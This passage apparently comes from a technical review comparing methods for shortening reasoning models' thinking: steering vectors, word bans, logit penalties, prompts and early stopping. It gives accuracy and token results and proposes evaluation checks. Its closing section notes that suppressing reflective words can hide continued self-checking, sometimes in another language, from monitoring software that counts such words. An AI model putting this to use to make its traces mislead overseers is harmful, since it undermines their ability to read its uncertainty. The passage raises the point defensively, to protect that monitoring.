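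The acceptable margin of accuracy loss depends on how accurate the model already is. On 997 easy GSM8K problems, VERS lowered accuracy by 0.78 points, which means the share of wrong answers rose from 1.08% to 1.86%, an increase of about 70%. A 2-point margin on these problems would allow the number of errors to nearly triple.

### Unfinished answers and loops

Most teams count a response that hits the length limit as wrong and record the limit as its length. This is reasonable, but a few such responses can dominate both average length and accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 responses finish after 5,000 tokens each and 10 loop until they hit a limit of 32,768. The average length is 7,777 tokens. If an intervention stops five of the loops, so that those responses also finish after 5,000 tokens, the average falls by 18% to 6,388, even though the other 90 responses are no shorter. If four of those five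 responses are right, accuracy also rises by 4 percentage points.

Breaking loops is useful, but it isn't the same as removing redundant re-checks, and a higher token limit or different sampling settings might also break them. Suppression can also cause loops. When Hu and colleagues removed all of the activation's component along their vector, 1.1% of MATH-500 responses collapsed into repetition, and the average thinking was 147 tokens longer than at a milder setting. If the looping responses ran to the limit, they account for the whole increase.

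A report should give four numbers for each setting: the share of responses that finished, hit the limit, looped, and lacked a usable answer. Averaging only the responses that didn't fail can mislead, because the two versions may fail on different problems. To compare lengths, one can give the average over the problems that both versions finished, alongside the overall average.

### Time and total cost

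Generating fewer tokens doesn't always save time. A method that cuts the number of tokens by 20% but makes each one take 25% longer takes just as long overall.

Steering adds almost no computation. Chen and colleagues timed SEAL on 50 MATH-500 problems with the Transformers library and one GPU. For the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, average time per problem fell 33%, from 94.6 to 63.5 seconds, while token count fell 29%. Time fell slightly more than token count because each token takes longer to generate when the context is long. The gain may differ on a busy server that handles many requests together.

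Token counts should cover everything the model generates, including tentative answers and repeated attempts. Vitenko calculated the tokens needed per accepted answer when software checks each answer and the unmodified model takes over after two failed attempts by the shortened one. On 400 MATH problems with Qwen3-1.7B, the unmodified model alone needed 13,084 tokens, compared with 11,084 for SEAL, 9,688 for VERS at half strength and 9,083 for DEER, the early-stopping method. This measure suits tasks with an automatic check, such as code with tests. In other tasks, the harm from a wrong answer can far outweigh the benefit of using fewer tokens.

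### Checks to run

Before anyone relies on a setting, these checks are worth running on problems that played no part in choosing it:

1. Report accuracy at several difficulty levels. For VERS on MATH-500, the change was 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 points from the easiest level to the hardest, which the average of −3.05 conceals.
2. Include problems that the model often fails. On 400 MATH problems, steering the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points from 99.2%. On 128 competition problems, it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points.
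3. Test tasks outside mathematics, especially the intended one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a logit penalty raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 0.4 points and lowered its coding score by 1.4.
4. Measure error recovery, with the planted-error test and by counting how many wrong first answers the model still corrects.
5. Compare both single-answer accuracy and pass@k, if users will sample several answers.
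6. Read some traces, including a few of the longest, and look for skipped steps and changes of language. At full strength, VERS made Qwen3-1.7B switch into Chinese in 37% of its responses to competition problems.

Single-answer accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. When Yu and colleagues prompted a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model to avoid reflective words, its single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 15.1% to 6.7%, while pass@16 rose from 35.3% to 40.0%. All the scores with this prompt are multiples of one thirtieth, so they probably come from a single set of samples, and both changes could be due to chance.

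Pass@k also means little on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts.

### Logit methods against steering

Three of the steering papers compare their method directly with a logit method. Each paper's team ran both methods, so the logit method may not have performed as well as it could.

Chen and colleagues gave the logit penalty a fair amount of tuning. They tried strengths of 1, 3, 10 and 20 on words that signal reflection or a change of approach, and 3 generally worked best. With ordinary sampling, averaged over three runs, these were the results. Each cell gives accuracy in percent and the change in length:

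| Model and test | Unmodified | Logit penalty | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 79.9 | 80.3 (−20%) | 81.6 (−26%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 89.7 | 90.3 (−15%) | 91.3 (−19%) |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 91.1 | 92.1 (−14%) | 92.5 (−13%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, code | 29.6 | 28.2 (−12%) | 32.2 (−15%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 49.7 | 53.8 (−11%) | 56.3 (−11%) |
| QwQ-32B, code | 76.2 | 81.5 (−8%) | 82.8 (−12%) |

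SEAL was more accurate in all six cases, but on MATH-500 its advantage over the penalty was within one standard error for every model, and the two methods scored almost the same on QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, the penalty raised the smallest model's MATH-500 score by 9.6 points, almost as much as the 11.0 points from SEAL.

Yan and colleagues compared ReflCtrl with NoWait's ban on two distilled models, using GSM8K and MATH-500. They report that ReflCtrl loses less accuracy at similar lengths, but they show the results only as curves. They also point out that ReflCtrl's strength can be adjusted, whereas NoWait can only be on or off. But a logit penalty can be adjusted too, so the natural comparison would have been a penalty with several values of α, which they didn't test.

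Vitenko's comparison is the most careful. It uses Qwen3-1.7B and a ban on eight words that open doubtful paragraphs. One version of the ban applies everywhere, and the other only at the start of a paragraph after the first 256 tokens, which is also where VERS steers. SEAL appears at its default strength and at one tuned on separate development questions, and DEER uses its official settings. Each cell gives the change in length, then the change in accuracy in percentage points:

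| Method | 400 MATH problems, 1.7B | 128 competition problems, 1.7B | 128 competition problems, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERS, main strength | −32.2%, −3.1 | −14.1%, −7.0 | −11.1%, −3.2 |
| VERS, half strength | −29.8%, −1.6 | −11.7%, −5.6 | not run |
| Ban at paragraph starts | −24.8%, −2.6 | −12.6%, −6.5 | −13.1%, −2.6 |
| Ban everywhere | −30.5%, −5.1 | not run | not run |
| SEAL, default | −16.4%, −1.1 | −3.7%, −4.3 | −6.3%, −2.1 |
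| SEAL, tuned | −18.6%, −1.8 | not run | not run |
| DEER | −37.6%, −2.9 | −7.6%, −2.2 | −8.5%, −2.7 |

On the MATH problems, half-strength VERS saved 5.0 percentage points more of the tokens than the ban at paragraph starts, and its accuracy was 1.0 point higher, with an interval from −0.4 to +2.4. SEAL's more ordinary vector lost less accuracy than the ban but also saved fewer tokens, so the choice between them depends on how much accuracy and token savings each matter.

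Limiting the ban to the start of paragraphs roughly halved the loss of accuracy and kept four fifths of the saving, so this is probably the better way to use a ban.

On the competition problems, no method met the 2-point margin on either model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the ban shortened the thinking slightly more than VERS and lost slightly less accuracy, though differences this small could be chance. When the results are this close, the logit method is the better choice because it is simpler and, unlike steering, doesn't need access to the model's layers.

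Vitenko didn't test a mild logit penalty either, so only Chen and colleagues have directly compared steering with an adjustable penalty. The difference they found on mathematics was small.

Hu and colleagues compared Reflection Steering only with other steering methods, so their results don't help to decide between the two approaches. They do show that a competing method can perform poorly at its default settings. On MATH-500, ReflCtrl made Qwen3-8B's thinking 2.4% longer, and CREST, which steers selected attention heads, made Qwen3-30B-A3B's thinking 8.0% longer. Both might have done better with some tuning.

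### Prompts, early stopping and no thinking

Asking a model to be brief takes almost no effort. On the full GSM8K test, Vitenko's prompt ("Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations.") cut token use by 34.9% and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. VERS cut token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On the 322 harder questions in that test, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while VERS left it about the same.

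The savings depend on the wording of the prompt. This one saved 30.3% on the development questions, while another request for brevity saved only 5.9%. They also depend on the model. In the NoWait paper, Wang and colleagues gave QwQ-32B-Preview a token budget in the prompt, which saved 3% on AIME 2024 and 12% on AMC 2023, while the ban saved 36% and 18%. It is reasonable to try two or three prompts first and intervene in the model only if they have little effect.

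Early stopping saved the most tokens in Vitenko's MATH comparison and lost about as much accuracy as full-strength VERS. On the competition problems, DEER had the smallest estimated loss of accuracy on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. DEER doesn't need a word list or a vector, but Vitenko counted the tokens in its tentative answers and not the delay they cause.

Vitenko also tested what a model loses by stopping early. On 387 questions, mostly from GSM8K and deliberately weighted towards difficult ones, Qwen3-1.7B thought until four tentative answers in a row agreed, typically after 540 tokens. It then continued from the same text in several ways:

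| After the answer settles | Accuracy | Further thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| Close the thinking and write an answer | 49.4% | 0 |
| Keep thinking normally | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Keep thinking with VERS | 53.0% | 588 |
| Keep thinking with an ordinary steering vector | 54.5% | 1,468 |

When a model's tentative answers agree, it has not always finished working out its answer. Ending the thinking at that point and having the model write its answer lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, close to the gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points that Kang and colleagues attributed to the text after a model's first answer. Steering after that point kept accuracy about the same, although the interval for VERS runs from −3.2 to +2.7 points. This is the best direct support so far for suppressing reflection only after the model has an answer. The saving doesn't account for generating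 the tentative answers needed to detect that point.

Skipping the thinking altogether saves far more tokens but also lowers accuracy far more. With an empty thinking phase, Qwen3-32B used 1,240 tokens per problem on AMC 2023 instead of 6,424, and its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 59.5%. Wang and colleagues limited these runs to 10,000 tokens instead of 32,768, but the responses were so short that the limit can't explain much of the drop.

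### What readers of the trace lose

The word "wait" in a model's thinking is only a weak signal of uncertainty, though readers often take it as a sign of doubt. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of each token's probabilities in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's GSM8K traces. The entropy averaged 0.73 in steps just before a re-check and 0.60 in other steps, but the two groups overlapped a lot.

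Suppressing reflective words can remove the words without stopping the model from checking its work. In one of Vitenko's examples, the unmodified model wrote 13 paragraphs expressing doubt about the area of an ellipse. With the ban, a search for English doubt words found none, but the model was still checking its work in Chinese. With VERS at half strength, one geometric check remained, with no reflective word to mark it. Chen and colleagues found that the logit penalty increased the number of re-checks phrased in other words, while SEAL reduced it.

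A reader, or monitoring software that counts reflective words, could therefore mistake a suppressed trace for a confident one. Recording the intervention alongside each trace helps prevent this. Token probabilities from before any penalty is applied also indicate the model's uncertainty more directly than its choice of words does.
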